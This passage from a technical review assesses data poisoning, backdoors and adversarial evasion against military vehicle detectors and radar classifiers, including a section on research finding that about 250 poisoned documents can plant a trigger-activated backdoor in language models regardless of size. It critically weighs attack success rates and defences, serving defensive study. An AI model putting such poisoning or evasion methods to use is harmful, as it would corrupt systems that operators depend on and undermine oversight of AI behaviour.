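The networks also receive a list of the points on the vehicle that return the strongest echoes. With 40% of labels wrong, the method reached 98.1% when the errors were spread over all vehicle types and 90.7% when they were between similar types. An earlier method that used only the images reached 96.4% in the first case, so the radar physics added little there.

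A harder test used versions of the BMP-2 and T-72 that were missing from the training set. With 30% random label errors, ordinary training reached 58.2% and the new method 81.6%. Without a result for correct labels, it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the wrong labels and how much from the unfamiliar versions.

These methods assume that a network learns mislabelled images more slowly than correctly labelled ones, so they may not work as well against a deliberate attack. If every mislabelled image contains the same conspicuous pattern, or trigger, the network may learn a mislabelled tank quickly, and the sorting step would then treat the label as correct. Fu and colleagues did not test this.

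### The TNO experiment

Random errors are also of limited use to an adversary, since they must affect hundreds of images and the damage shows up in any test with correct labels. A backdoor would be more useful because the compromised model could pass such a test.

In the TNO poisoning study, Liezenga and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor in a military detector. They collected 1,456 public pictures of 2,438 vehicles in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. They then added a small patch to some of the training images, changed the label of every object in those images to "military truck", and fine-tuned two public detectors on the altered dataset. If the backdoor works, adding the patch to a new picture should make the detector classify every vehicle in it as a military truck.

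The ranges below cover nine patch sizes, which had no consistent effect.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | F1 score on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | 94.2% | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0% | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1% | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | None | 94.9% | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2% | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1% | 17.3–39.4% |
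| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7% | 37.1–49.5% |

With 20% of the images poisoned, the attack on YOLOv10 almost never worked. At the next poisoning level, the highest success rate was 39.4%, which looks like an outlier because the second-highest was 24.0% and the average was 23%. With 40% poisoned, the attack succeeded nearly half the time at best, but the detector performed so poorly on ordinary images that its developer would probably have rejected it.

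Even these success rates overstate the effect of the trigger. Liezenga and colleagues found that the detectors often misclassified vehicles as trucks in clean images too, at rates similar to or higher than the attack success rate. Subtracting this error rate would leave little or no effect from the trigger in many of these runs. A detector could reach such success rates while ignoring the patch completely, because if 40% of the tank pictures are labeled "truck", it will learn that tanks are often trucks.

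The mislabelling would also be easy to find. If 20% of the images have wrong labels, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 99% chance of seeing at least one. If 1% were mislabelled, the chance would be 18%, so an attack that worked at that level would be far more dangerous.

The experiment is weaker evidence about other data. The pictures came from the web and mostly show large vehicles from the ground, whereas many military users need to recognize small ones from the air. The team also inserted the patches digitally for both training and testing. A physical patch on a tank would look different as distance and light changed, which might weaken the attack further. But the study does not rule out that an adversary with a better method could do more damage.

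### Results on public datasets

TNO modified an attack from *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced backdoors for object detectors. *BadDet* describes attacks with four goals, all using "person" as the target class, and in each the adversary changed both the images and their labels. The table gives the results for two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, trained on a poisoned version of COCO. The last column gives the results after Chan and colleagues fine-tuned the same detectors on clean images from VOC, another public dataset of everyday pictures.

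| What the trigger should do | Images poisoned | Success on COCO | Success after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a person appear where there is none | 10% | 95.4–95.8% | 92.1–93.8% |
| Make a nearby object count as a person | 30% | 59.4–62.8% | 17.6–18.1% |
| Make every object in the image count as a person | 30% | 47.4–48.5% | 13.9–14.5% |
| Make a person disappear | 20% | 57.4–80.0% | 50.9–63.0% |

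These attacks worked better than TNO's and reduced ordinary performance less. The attack in the third row corresponds to TNO's version. With 30% of images poisoned, it fooled YOLOv3 48.5% of the time on COCO, compared with at most 28.9% of the time on the military pictures.

Liezenga and colleagues also cite a success rate of 75.7% for this attack on VOC. That number may be a misprint, because it is identical to the rate for renaming a single nearby object with the same detector, and Chan and colleagues state that renaming every object always had a lower success rate. The gap between the public and the military results may therefore be smaller than it seems.

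For the disappearing person, the researchers checked whether the patch worked simply by covering part of the body. They added the same patch to images given to a clean detector, which missed fewer than 5% of the people. A similar control would make TNO's results easier to interpret, because it would separate the backdoor's effect from errors the detector would make anyway.

### Why detectors are harder to poison

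An image classifier assigns one label to the whole picture, so a poisoning attack only has to change that label. A detector scores many candidate boxes, and several of them usually overlap the same vehicle. To hide a tank, the attack has to lower the "tank" score in all of those boxes, because the detector still reports the tank if one score stays high enough. Suppose six boxes cover the tank and the trigger suppresses each with a probability of 90%. If these events were independent, the trigger would suppress all six only 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). The true figure would be higher because the boxes share most of their features.

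The detector must also learn which object the trigger applies to. A picture may show a tank with the patch and two cars without it, and the patch shrinks or grows with distance. Making the detector report an object that isn't there is much easier, because the detector only has to learn the patch as another kind of object. This explains why Chan and colleagues succeeded at this more than 95% of the time with the lowest share of poisoned images. In military use, such a backdoor would let a small marking serve as a decoy.

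Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, found that renaming often fails even when the usual attack success rate counts it as a success. The rate requires only that the detector report the false class, even if it also reports the true one. When the team repeated the BadDet attack on COCO with three detectors, the success rate was above 99% on each, but the detectors still found the true class of 45% to 76% of the attacked objects. In those cases, an operator would see two boxes around the same vehicle, one labeled "truck" and one labeled "tank", which is confusing but does not hide the tank.

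How often this happens depends on the detector. On a set of traffic signs with the trigger in a fixed position, Faster R-CNN still reported the true class for 86% of attacked signs, but YOLOv5 did so for only 3%. Duplicate boxes are therefore unlikely to explain all the weak results with TNO's YOLO detectors.

The differences are just as large for attacks that hide objects. Dunnett and colleagues tried one that deletes the poisoned signs from the training labels. It hid 94% of the signs from DINO, a transformer-based detector unrelated to the DINOv2 model in earlier sections, but only 4% from Faster R-CNN. On photographs of real signs with physical triggers, the rates were 70% and 0.5%. Poisoning a larger share of the images mostly damaged ordinary performance and did not make the attacks reliable against the more resistant detectors. Detectors are harder to poison on average, but it would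 be unwise to assume this of a particular detector without testing it.

### Backdoors in downloaded models

An adversary who controls the whole training process has an easier task. Dunnett and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective whenever the detector recognized the true class of an object with the trigger. The attack hid 93% to 98% of the traffic signs from the four detectors tested. On photographs of real signs, it hid 60% to 85%.

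Developers who start from such a model would have no poisoned images to inspect, and ordinary tests might not reveal a problem. On COCO, one detector scored only about one point lower when poisoned, although another, DINO, scored six points lower.

Fine-tuning on clean images gives limited protection. Chan and colleagues found that it mostly removed the renaming backdoors but left the other two largely intact. They argue that renaming depends on what the detector has learned about each class. In COCO, for example, "tv" covers only televisions, while in VOC it includes monitors and laptops. After fine-tuning, the trigger caused the detector to label only 5% of these objects as people, compared with 38% of cars. Creating a phantom person, by contrast, requires only that the detector still respond to the patch.

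The detectors in that experiment kept "person" as a class throughout. A military developer often replaces the whole class list, so a backdoor that makes the detector report a person might have no effect or an unpredictable one. Neither team tested this case, although it is the most relevant one for a developer who turns a public model into a tank detector.

Fine-tuning helped less when the clean set was very small. When Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, about 2% and 4% of the traffic-sign training set, the trigger still hid more than 40% of the signs in most cases. Military developers often have about this many images, so they can't count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. They could also inspect the finished model, an approach that the US intelligence research agency IARPA studied in its TrojAI programme.

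### Poison with correct labels

Clean-label attacks need far fewer images, at least against classifiers. The adversary typically chooses a picture of a tank for the model to misclassify, then slightly alters pictures of trucks so that the network represents them internally much like that tank. A reviewer sees trucks labeled "truck" and finds nothing wrong. During training, the network learns to associate that region of its internal representation with trucks, so it classifies the chosen tank picture, which falls in the same region, as a truck.

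Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested three such attacks on CIFAR-10, poisoning 500 of the 50,000 images (1%). With no defence, the most effective attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials, another in 75% to 100%, and the weakest in 15% to 35%. Four backdoor attacks, also with correct labels and 1% of images poisoned, had success rates of 90% to 94%.

People are poor at finding poisoned images that have altered features but correct labels. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of them.

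The results without a trigger are less alarming for a military user than they look. Each trial targeted a single test picture that the adversary had in advance, but nobody can predict exactly what picture a drone will take of a tank. In two of the three attacks, the adversary also knew which pretrained network the victim would use. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the strongest attack succeeded in only 30% of trials when 250 of the 100,000 training images were poisoned.

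The backdoors are a more realistic threat because they work on any picture that contains the trigger. But these experiments used classifiers and tiny photographs. Liezenga and colleagues expect the risk to grow considerably if someone transfers clean-label methods to detectors, because the attack would then need fewer images and pass manual inspection.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

The studies above report poison as a percentage of the training set, but the number of poisoned examples may matter more. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after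 a certain phrase.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. These documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack failed with 100 documents. The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned an existing model to answer harmful requests after a trigger.

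Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. If detectors behave the same way, making a public image collection larger doesn't dilute the poison, and it gives an adversary more places to insert poisoned images.

The figure of 250 poisoned samples for language models does not apply to image detectors. When TNO poisoned 20% of its training images, up to about 290 in total, the attack on YOLOv10 succeeded at most 10% of the time. The trigger phrase for a language model is the same every time, while a patch in a photograph changes with the background. It is also easier to make a model produce gibberish than to suppress every detection box around a tank. Other attacks and detectors may need many more or many fewer than 250 images.

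It is also uncertain whether detectors follow the general rule. Liezenga and colleagues varied the share of poisoned images in a single dataset, so the number and share of poisoned images rose together and their effects cannot be separated. An experiment could separate them by keeping the number of poisoned images at, say, 200 while increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 10,000. No one seems to have published such an experiment on a military detector.

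Later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, which matters when a developer fine-tunes a public model. In the language-model experiments, at least 1,700 further training steps on clean text slowly reduced the attack's success. The speed depended on how the poison was mixed into the earlier data, but the researchers had too few cases to explain why. Chan and colleagues created backdoors that persisted, so developers can't rely on this effect in detectors.

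For a small military library, the most useful number may be the share of a single class that is poisoned. Chan and colleagues also tried to hide sheep instead of people from the detector. Because sheep are rare in the dataset, they poisoned only 1% of the images. The trigger still hid 37% of the sheep, compared with 5% for a clean detector. This is less than the 67% for people with 20% of the images poisoned, but it shows that poisoning a small share of a dataset can do considerable damage to a rare class. In a library of 2,000 images, with 50 for each of 40 vehicle types, poisoning 20 images of one type would affect 1% of the library but 40% of that type.

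### Searching for patches

A developer can search the training set for poisoned images before using it. Most of the methods that Liezenga and colleagues tried for this were slow or inaccurate on varied scenes, so they designed their own, called AutoDetect. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Having learned from ordinary photographs, the network rebuilds ordinary scenery well and unusual patterns badly. The method works in three steps:

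1. Rebuild the image and measure the error at every pixel.
2. Average the errors over small overlapping squares and take the worst square.
3. Flag the image if this square is worse than a chosen share, such as 95%, of the squares in images known to be clean.

On the military pictures, AutoDetect reached an AUROC of 0.941, which means it rated a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 94% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and the best existing method in the comparison reached 0.902 on the same pictures.

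AUROC does not depend on how common poisoned images are, but precision does. Half of the test images were poisoned, and AutoDetect reached an accuracy of 95% on VOC, where it did slightly better. Suppose the method catches 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half of 2,000 images are poisoned, it flags 950 of them and 50 clean ones, for a precision of 95%. If only 20 are poisoned, it flags 19 of them and 99 clean ones, and precision drops to 16%. That could still be useful, because a reviewer would examine 118 images instead of 2,000.

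However, AutoDetect was no better than chance at finding the smallest patches. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such patches would poison a detector, although their own 39.4% result came from one. The method is also unlikely to find clean-label poison spread thinly over a whole image. The team did not measure whether removing the flagged images and retraining would stop an attack.

AutoDetect also needs a sample of clean images from the same domain, and the team used 99 military pictures. Checking 99 images by hand is manageable, but missing a poisoned one could matter. Han and colleagues cite tests of five other defences that rely on a clean sample, and all five failed once slightly less than 1% of the sample was poisoned. One failed with a single poisoned image among 100. AutoDetect was not among the five, so it may be less sensitive.

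Chan and colleagues proposed Detector Cleanse, which searches for triggers while the detector is in use. It blends pieces of other pictures into each detected object. This should make the predicted class of a real object less certain, while a strong trigger keeps the prediction almost unchanged. In a test against phantom objects on 500 clean and 500 poisoned images, the reported accuracy at a middle setting was 91.0%, with 4.1% of images wrongly accepted and 4.9% wrongly rejected.

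These three numbers add up to 100%, so the error rates seem to be percentages of all 1,000 images. In that case, the method rejected almost 10% of the clean images. On a drone feed where nearly every frame is clean, it would flag about one frame in ten, which is probably too many for an operator to check.

### Cleaning from verified examples

SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, uses a few images that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. For CIFAR-10, the default is 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate dataset turns every image into a list of numbers, and the software compares each training image with all 22. The estimated probability that image i is poisoned is

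Σⱼ exp(τ × sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ × sᵢⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and verified image j, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and τ controls how much the most similar examples dominate. SAGE removes an image if the result is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all 20 clean ones. The result is 0.67, and SAGE removes the image. If the similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.7, the result would be 0.42, and the image would stay.

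Against the three attacks without a trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and reduced the attacks' success rate to 5% or less. It removed 1.5% to 2% of the training set, and between a third and a half of the removed images were clean. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

The four backdoors were harder to remove. After cleaning, they still succeeded 13%, 27%, 34% and 46% of the time. Another method reduced all four rates to about 10% or less, but it discarded so much data that the classifier was only about 50% accurate. An incomplete search can still help. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only half of the poisoned images, but the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

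The hardest part in practice may be finding the two poisoned examples. If 1% of the images are poisoned and a reviewer misses 86% of those, the reviewer would have to inspect roughly 1,400 images to find two. An investigation after a suspicious failure might find them faster. The clean examples also have to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose them at random, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, which would be a serious loss for a developer with few images.

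SAGE has not been shown to work on detectors or radar. Its network learned from everyday photographs similar to those it later cleaned, and a radar version would need a comparable collection of radar images. An adversary who knew the method could also try to make the poisoned images less alike.

### Checking where images came from

Provenance checks are meant to establish who made an image, who labelled it and whether anyone has changed it since. Many large public datasets are lists of web links, so the image behind a link can change after curators select it. Han and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others showing that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying expired web domains.

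A developer can detect such a swap by comparing each downloaded file's digital fingerprint with the one recorded when the dataset was compiled. The same check works for pretrained models if the recorded fingerprint comes from a source the adversary doesn't control. None of the experiments in this section measured how much protection this gives.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the file is unchanged. It doesn't reveal whether the picture was poisoned before the curators found it or whether a contractor mislabeled it. Military collections face a further problem because an opponent can publish photographs of its own vehicles or stage a scene for a reconnaissance drone to record. The drone's images would have a perfect record of origin, but the developer would still have to check them for suspicious patterns, such as the same marking on every tank.

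## Experiments that alter what the sensor sees

A model trained only on clean, verified images can still misidentify a vehicle if an adversary alters the vehicle or its image after the model is deployed. Researchers have tested this evasion at three levels of realism. Most experiments change pixels in stored images, others add simulated objects to a scene, and a few photograph printed patterns outdoors. The effects are largest on stored images and smallest in a trial that covered a whole car.

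### Why a small change can flip the answer

When an image changes slightly, a network's score for "tank" changes by roughly the sum of each pixel's change times the score's sensitivity to that pixel. The sensitivity can be positive or negative.

An 800 by 800 image has 640,000 pixels, each of which can be changed by up to 3% of the brightness range. Random changes mostly cancel, as in the problem that Schmidt and colleagues studied, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, here 800. An adversary can make all 640,000 changes lower the network's score. If every pixel were equally sensitive, the chosen pattern would move the score about 800 times as far as typical random noise of the same strength. Real networks respond less regularly, but the calculation explains why a pattern that looks like faint noise can do far more damage than random noise.

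An adversary who wants to hide a vehicle from a detector only has to push its score below the operator's threshold, but to have it misidentified, the adversary must make a wrong class score higher than the correct one.

An adversary who knows the network can calculate its sensitivities with the same mathematics that developers use to train it, but adjusts the image to increase errors instead of adjusting the weights to reduce them. An alteration developed on a substitute network may also work on the real one, which researchers call transfer, but only if the two networks have similar sensitivities.

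### Military vehicles on stored video

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of TNO tried to hide military vehicles from a detector. They used a public database of videos of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, a pickup and an SUV. Each vehicle drove in a circle at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres, so the cameras saw it from all sides. The cameras recorded visible light by day and heat (mid-wave infrared) by day and night.

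The team trained a separate YOLOv3 detector for each of these three kinds of video. With full knowledge of each detector, it calculated one fixed pattern that software added to every frame. The pattern changed no pixel by more than 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. The team developed the pattern using only the BMP-2 and the SUV and tested it on the other seven vehicles.

| Video | mAP50 without the pattern | mAP50 with the pattern | Median reduction |
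|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, day | 62 | 2 | 97% |
| Thermal, night | 63 | 8 | 89% |
| Visible light, day | 70 | 19 | 78% |

The abstract reports a median reduction of more than 95% for the seven vehicles, but this is true only of the daytime thermal video. The abstract gives the same figure for a second pattern, which the team developed at 1,500 metres and tested at seven other distances. In the detailed results, however, the reductions for that pattern range from 78% to 100%, with a median of 90%.

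Random noise of the same strength reduced mAP by less than 1%, so the arrangement of the pattern caused the damage. But the detector was already weak. At 4,500 metres its mAP50 was only 10 without any attack, so losing all of that means little. Although the seven vehicles were not used to make the pattern, the detector had trained on frames from the same videos. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and van Lier and colleagues note that the effect on stronger detectors is unknown.

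The attack requires knowledge of the detector's inner workings and access to its video feed. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that an adversary could get such access to a military sensor, as do Van Lier and colleagues and RAND, a US research organisation.

The team tested each pattern on the other two kinds of video to see how well it transferred. The table shows the average reduction in mAP.

| Pattern developed on | Tested on thermal, day | Tested on thermal, night | Tested on visible light |
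|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Thermal, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible light, day | 7% | 2% | 75% |

Each kind of video had its own detector, so these tests changed the images and the model together, and their effects cannot be separated. The three detectors also shared an architecture, a pretrained starting point and the same nine training vehicles. An opponent's detector would probably differ more from any substitute than these three did from one another.

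A weaker pattern is harder to see but hides fewer vehicles. In a preliminary test on daytime thermal video, the detector found 70% of the vehicles with no pattern, 72% with the limit at 4/255, 37% at 6/255 and 4% at 8/255. The team judged that patterns became more noticeable from 9/255 upwards. Even a pattern that people miss adds fine detail that camera optics would normally blur. Van Lier and colleagues suggest that software might therefore detect it from the image's frequencies or from an unusually large compressed file, but they did not test these checks. They add that an operator may become suspicious if the detector suddenly reports nothing, not even ordinary cars.

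### Effect and visibility in radar images

Alterations are harder to hide in radar images, because these contain a few bright points on a fairly uniform background and the noise needed to fool a classifier tends to be conspicuous. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) therefore warps the stored image slightly instead of adding noise, and allows more warping in the terrain than in the vehicle.

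They tested the attack on MSTAR with eight networks that classified 96% to nearly 100% of the unaltered images correctly. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the attack succeeded on 78.6% of images on average, from 70.6% for ConvNeXt to 85.9% for Swin, a transformer. The best of eight other attacks averaged 74.1%, and a simple one that changes the image in a single step averaged 69.8%. These rates count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

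The bent images were closer to the originals than those of all eight rival methods on two of three measures. On structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images, they scored 0.57, while the rivals scored 0.44 to 0.56. The second measure compares the features that neural networks extract from images. On the third, based on the average squared change in pixel brightness, four of the rivals altered the images less. Moving a bright point by a pixel or two causes large differences in brightness even if the picture still looks natural. Zhang and colleagues report no test of whether radar analysts would notice the changes.

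Within their own method, allowing more bending generally raised both the success rate and the visibility.

Zhang and colleagues argue that bending the terrain works because the networks rely on the background. This is plausible, since Shaya's networks classified MSTAR images well even with no vehicle in them. But ConvNeXt was the hardest of the eight networks to fool, even though a small version of it relied on clutter more than any other network that Li and colleagues measured. Zhang's and Li's teams trained their networks differently, so this doesn't refute the argument, but reliance on the background may be only part of the explanation.

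### Training on altered images

Adversarial training is a common defence against such changes. At each training step, the developer applies a calculated harmful change to the current images and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. Zhang and colleagues tested this and two other defences on a ResNet. For comparison, they used PGD, a standard attack that adds noise in many small steps.

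| Defence | Success of the bending attack | Success of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| Adversarial training | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| JPEG compression | 78.6% | 46.2% |
| Averaging over noisy copies of the image | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The developer has to choose which changes to train against. Here the network trained on images altered by PGD, and it resisted PGD much better than bending. Compression also worked much better against PGD than against bending, presumably because it discards fine noise but leaves a bent shape mostly intact. Even with the best defence against bending, the attack succeeded nearly two-thirds of the time.

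Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, because the network learns to ignore features that are useful but easy to alter. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether this happened to their ResNet, which was 98% accurate on unaltered images before the defence.

Suppose adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 98% to 93%. On images altered by bending, accuracy would rise from about 18% (0.98 × 0.183) to 34% (0.93 × 0.370). Accuracy would fall by 5 points on clean images and rise by about 16.5 on altered ones, so the defence would raise overall accuracy only if an adversary altered more than about 23% of the images. A developer might still accept lower overall accuracy if missing a disguised tank is much worse than an ordinary error. With a small library, the loss on clean images could well be larger, since Schmidt and colleagues found that robust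 classification can require many more examples.

### Why radar limits an adversary

An adversary without access to the stored image has to change the scene. Radar forms its image from reflected microwaves, so a pattern of coloured paint that confuses a camera may barely change the radar image. To make a pattern appear in that image, the adversary has to build it from something that reflects or absorbs microwaves, or transmit false echoes with a jammer.

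The adversary also cannot set each pixel separately. A metal reflector produces a bright spot whose shape depends on the radar and on how its software forms the image. The spot brightens and fades as the radar's direction changes and disappears when the reflector faces away. A reflector cannot brighten a pixel in the vehicle's radar shadow, because radar waves do not reach the ground there. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) criticize an earlier simulated attack for assuming that a reflector could do this.

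People find radar images hard to read, so a military with many of them is likely to rely on software. This makes the adversary's job easier, because the alteration doesn't need to look as natural.

### Simulated reflectors around a vehicle

Lemeire and colleagues dropped the assumption, made in earlier simulations, that the adversary knew exactly where the radar would be. They used physics to calculate the echoes of a few metal reflectors, processed the echoes as a radar would, and added the result to MSTAR images. An optimization program then searched for the arrangement of reflectors that caused the most errors across many viewing directions. The researchers assumed the adversary knew the radar's specifications and the classifier, AConvNet, a small neural network for radar images that was 99.6% accurate without the attack.

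| Condition | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Viewing direction known exactly, one reflector | up to 99.2% |
| Viewing direction known to within 45°, one reflector | 47.3% |
| Direction unknown, standard number of reflectors | 69.1% |
| Direction unknown, twice as many reflectors | 82.2% |
| Standard number, placed at random | 7.4% |

The program calculated the attack in the first row for a single image and tested it on that same image, so the 99.2% is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. In the last row, which serves as a control, metal objects near a tank rarely confused the classifier by accident, so most of the 69.1% comes from the calculated arrangement.

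"Unknown direction" mainly means an unknown side of the vehicle. The MSTAR images in this study cover depression angles of only 15° and 17° for seven of the ten vehicle types, and also 30° and 45° for the other three. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an arrangement can work from all around a vehicle, but much weaker evidence that it would still work at steeper depression angles.

The adversary also needs images of the vehicle from many sides. When the program could use only views 90° apart, the success rate fell to 37.0%. An adversary protecting its own tank can collect images from many sides more easily than the opponent can, if it has a comparable radar.

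Transfer between networks was uneven. Arrangements calculated for AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Arrangements calculated for other substitute networks lost much of their effect on networks they were not designed for, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool throughout. These tests are easier than a real black-box attack because all the networks were trained on MSTAR. An opponent's classifier would be trained on different data, which Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge can weaken transfer.

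The simulation ignores echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull, as well as the vehicle blocking a reflector from view, and both effects could matter in the field. The reflectors' brightness relative to the vehicle is also an assumption, because MSTAR stores brightness on an arbitrary scale. The adversary would have to position everything precisely, and reflectors on the ground would lose their effect if the vehicle drove away. According to Lemeire and colleagues, no one has yet demonstrated such an attack physically against a radar of this kind.

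### Printed patterns seen from above

An adversary has more freedom against cameras, because a printer can reproduce most of a pattern's colours. But *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that many attacks on overhead images don't account for physical limits, such as whether a pattern could be applied to a vehicle as a vinyl wrap.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patterns inserted into stored pictures with printed ones outdoors. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of the detector, a YOLOv3 fine-tuned to find cars from above. Some patterns lay on the car's roof and others on the ground around it. The outdoor pictures were taken from a building about 40 metres high and a drone at about 60 metres. The table of outdoor results cites a 2022 paper, so those measurements may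 not be new.

| Measurement | Pattern on the roof | Pattern around the car |
|---|---|---|
| mAP on stored pictures, no pattern | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| mAP on stored pictures, random pattern | 20.0 | 27.3 |
| mAP on stored pictures, designed pattern | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Confidence lost on stored pictures | 73% | 86% |
| Confidence lost outdoors at 40 metres, two parked cars in sun | 75% and 72% | 57% and 25% |

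On stored pictures, the pattern around the car reduced the detector's confidence the most, but outdoors the roof pattern worked better on both cars. A designer who relied on stored pictures would therefore have chosen the wrong pattern. Woo and Lee suggest that a pattern on the ground works only while it keeps the right position relative to the car, which small placement errors or a change of viewpoint can upset, whereas a pattern on the roof moves with the car.

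A random pattern on the roof lowered mAP by 36 points and the designed one lowered it by 50, so a random pattern was enough to cause almost three-quarters of the loss. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the designed patterns. That fits their confidence measurements, where the random roof pattern caused a loss of only 29%, but it does not fit the mAP scores. The outdoor results include no random pattern, so they cannot show how much of the effect came from covering part of the car.

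At 40 metres, shade made little difference to the roof pattern's effect, and the detector's confidence fell by 75% and 80% on the two cars. When the cars moved, it fell by 66% and 71%. At 60 metres, the pattern reduced confidence by 49% and 25% in two tests in sun, but by 79% in shade. The weaker results in sun could mean that the effect fades with distance, since a pattern at 60 metres covers only 44% as many pixels as at 40 with the same camera. But the cameras, viewpoints and surroundings differed, and the result in shade was as strong as most of those at 40 metres. Tests at these heights are limited evidence of how the pattern would affect detection by military cameras several kilometres away.

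With no pattern present, simulated weather, including fog, rain and snow, lowered the detector's mAP on stored pictures from 56 to 34. The designed patterns on the roof or all around the car still reduced it to 10 or less. The simulated weather covered the whole picture, so it did not include moving shadows or a tree hiding part of the pattern.

A car can still be detected after its confidence score falls. If the detector normally gives a car a score of 0.90, a 75% loss lowers it to 0.23 and a 50% loss to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.25, the operator would miss the car after the 75% loss but still see it after the 50% loss. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 would make the car visible to the operator in both cases.

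Woo and Lee recommend searching vehicle surfaces for unusual patterns and comparing successive video frames, since a pattern that hides a car in one frame may fail in the next. AutoDetect does something similar to the first for training images. However, they cite a benchmark that found that accurately locating a pattern does not guarantee a good defence. Software that blanks out the pattern still leaves part of the car covered, and the random patterns show how much that alone can reduce detection. Treating the pattern itself as a reason for an alarm may be more useful.

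### A pattern covering a whole car

In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) covered a Peugeot 307 in a pattern designed against YOLOv3. They photographed it outdoors from many sides and tested six other detectors on the photographs, all trained on MS COCO. Because the pattern was not designed against these six, the test is closer to what an adversary could do without access to the opponent's system. The table shows how often each detector missed the car.

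| Detector | Plain car | Patterned car | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.9% | 17.0% | +13.1 |
| YOLOv8 | 4.7% | 10.5% | +5.8 |
| YOLO11 | 4.4% | 7.4% | +3.0 |
| RT-DETR | 0% | 2.5% | +2.5 |
| SSD | 14.1% | 12.7% | −1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.6% | 10.4% | −3.2 |

The pattern clearly affected YOLOv5, but the smaller changes may be chance. The team took the two sets of photographs about a week apart, under different light and from slightly different positions. If these differences could make Faster R-CNN miss the patterned car 3 percentage points less often, they could also explain the increases of 3 points or less. There were only 394 photographs, so if half showed the patterned car, RT-DETR's 2.5% amounts to about five missed cars.

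The effects were much larger in simulation, where the pattern raised YOLOv5's miss rate from 29% to 60% and RT-DETR's from 13% to 63%. The pattern affected RT-DETR more than YOLOv5 in simulation but much less outdoors. Di and colleagues attribute the weaker outdoor effect to changes in colour and light, and to the detail lost when they adapted the pattern to a different car and enlarged it. The uncovered windows, wheels and headlights also helped the detectors recognize the car. A pattern designed for this Peugeot might have worked better.

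The detectors' training may also matter. Di and colleagues suggest that learning from a very large and varied collection makes a detector rely more on a car's shape than on its surface. COCO contains many cars, while a military library may contain only a handful of photographs of a howitzer. The weak effect on these public detectors is therefore not strong evidence that a military detector trained on scarce data would resist equally well.

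In another 200 photographs taken between late afternoon and dusk, YOLOv5 missed the patterned car only 7.6% of the time. The team concludes that dim light hides the pattern's details, which is plausible, but the test had no photographs of the plain car at dusk. Faster R-CNN missed 0.5% of the patterned cars at dusk, compared with 13.6% of the plain cars by day, so the later photographs were probably easier for other reasons as well.

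In drone photographs taken from overhead, different detectors labelled the patterned car a snowboard, a mobile phone or a bottle. The pattern may well work better from above because the roof fills most of the view and the wheels and windows are largely hidden. But the team took only 26 of these photographs and reports neither a miss rate nor a comparison with the plain car. Detectors trained on everyday pictures also do poorly on aerial views of ordinary vehicles, as the STORE tests showed.

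### Using several sensors

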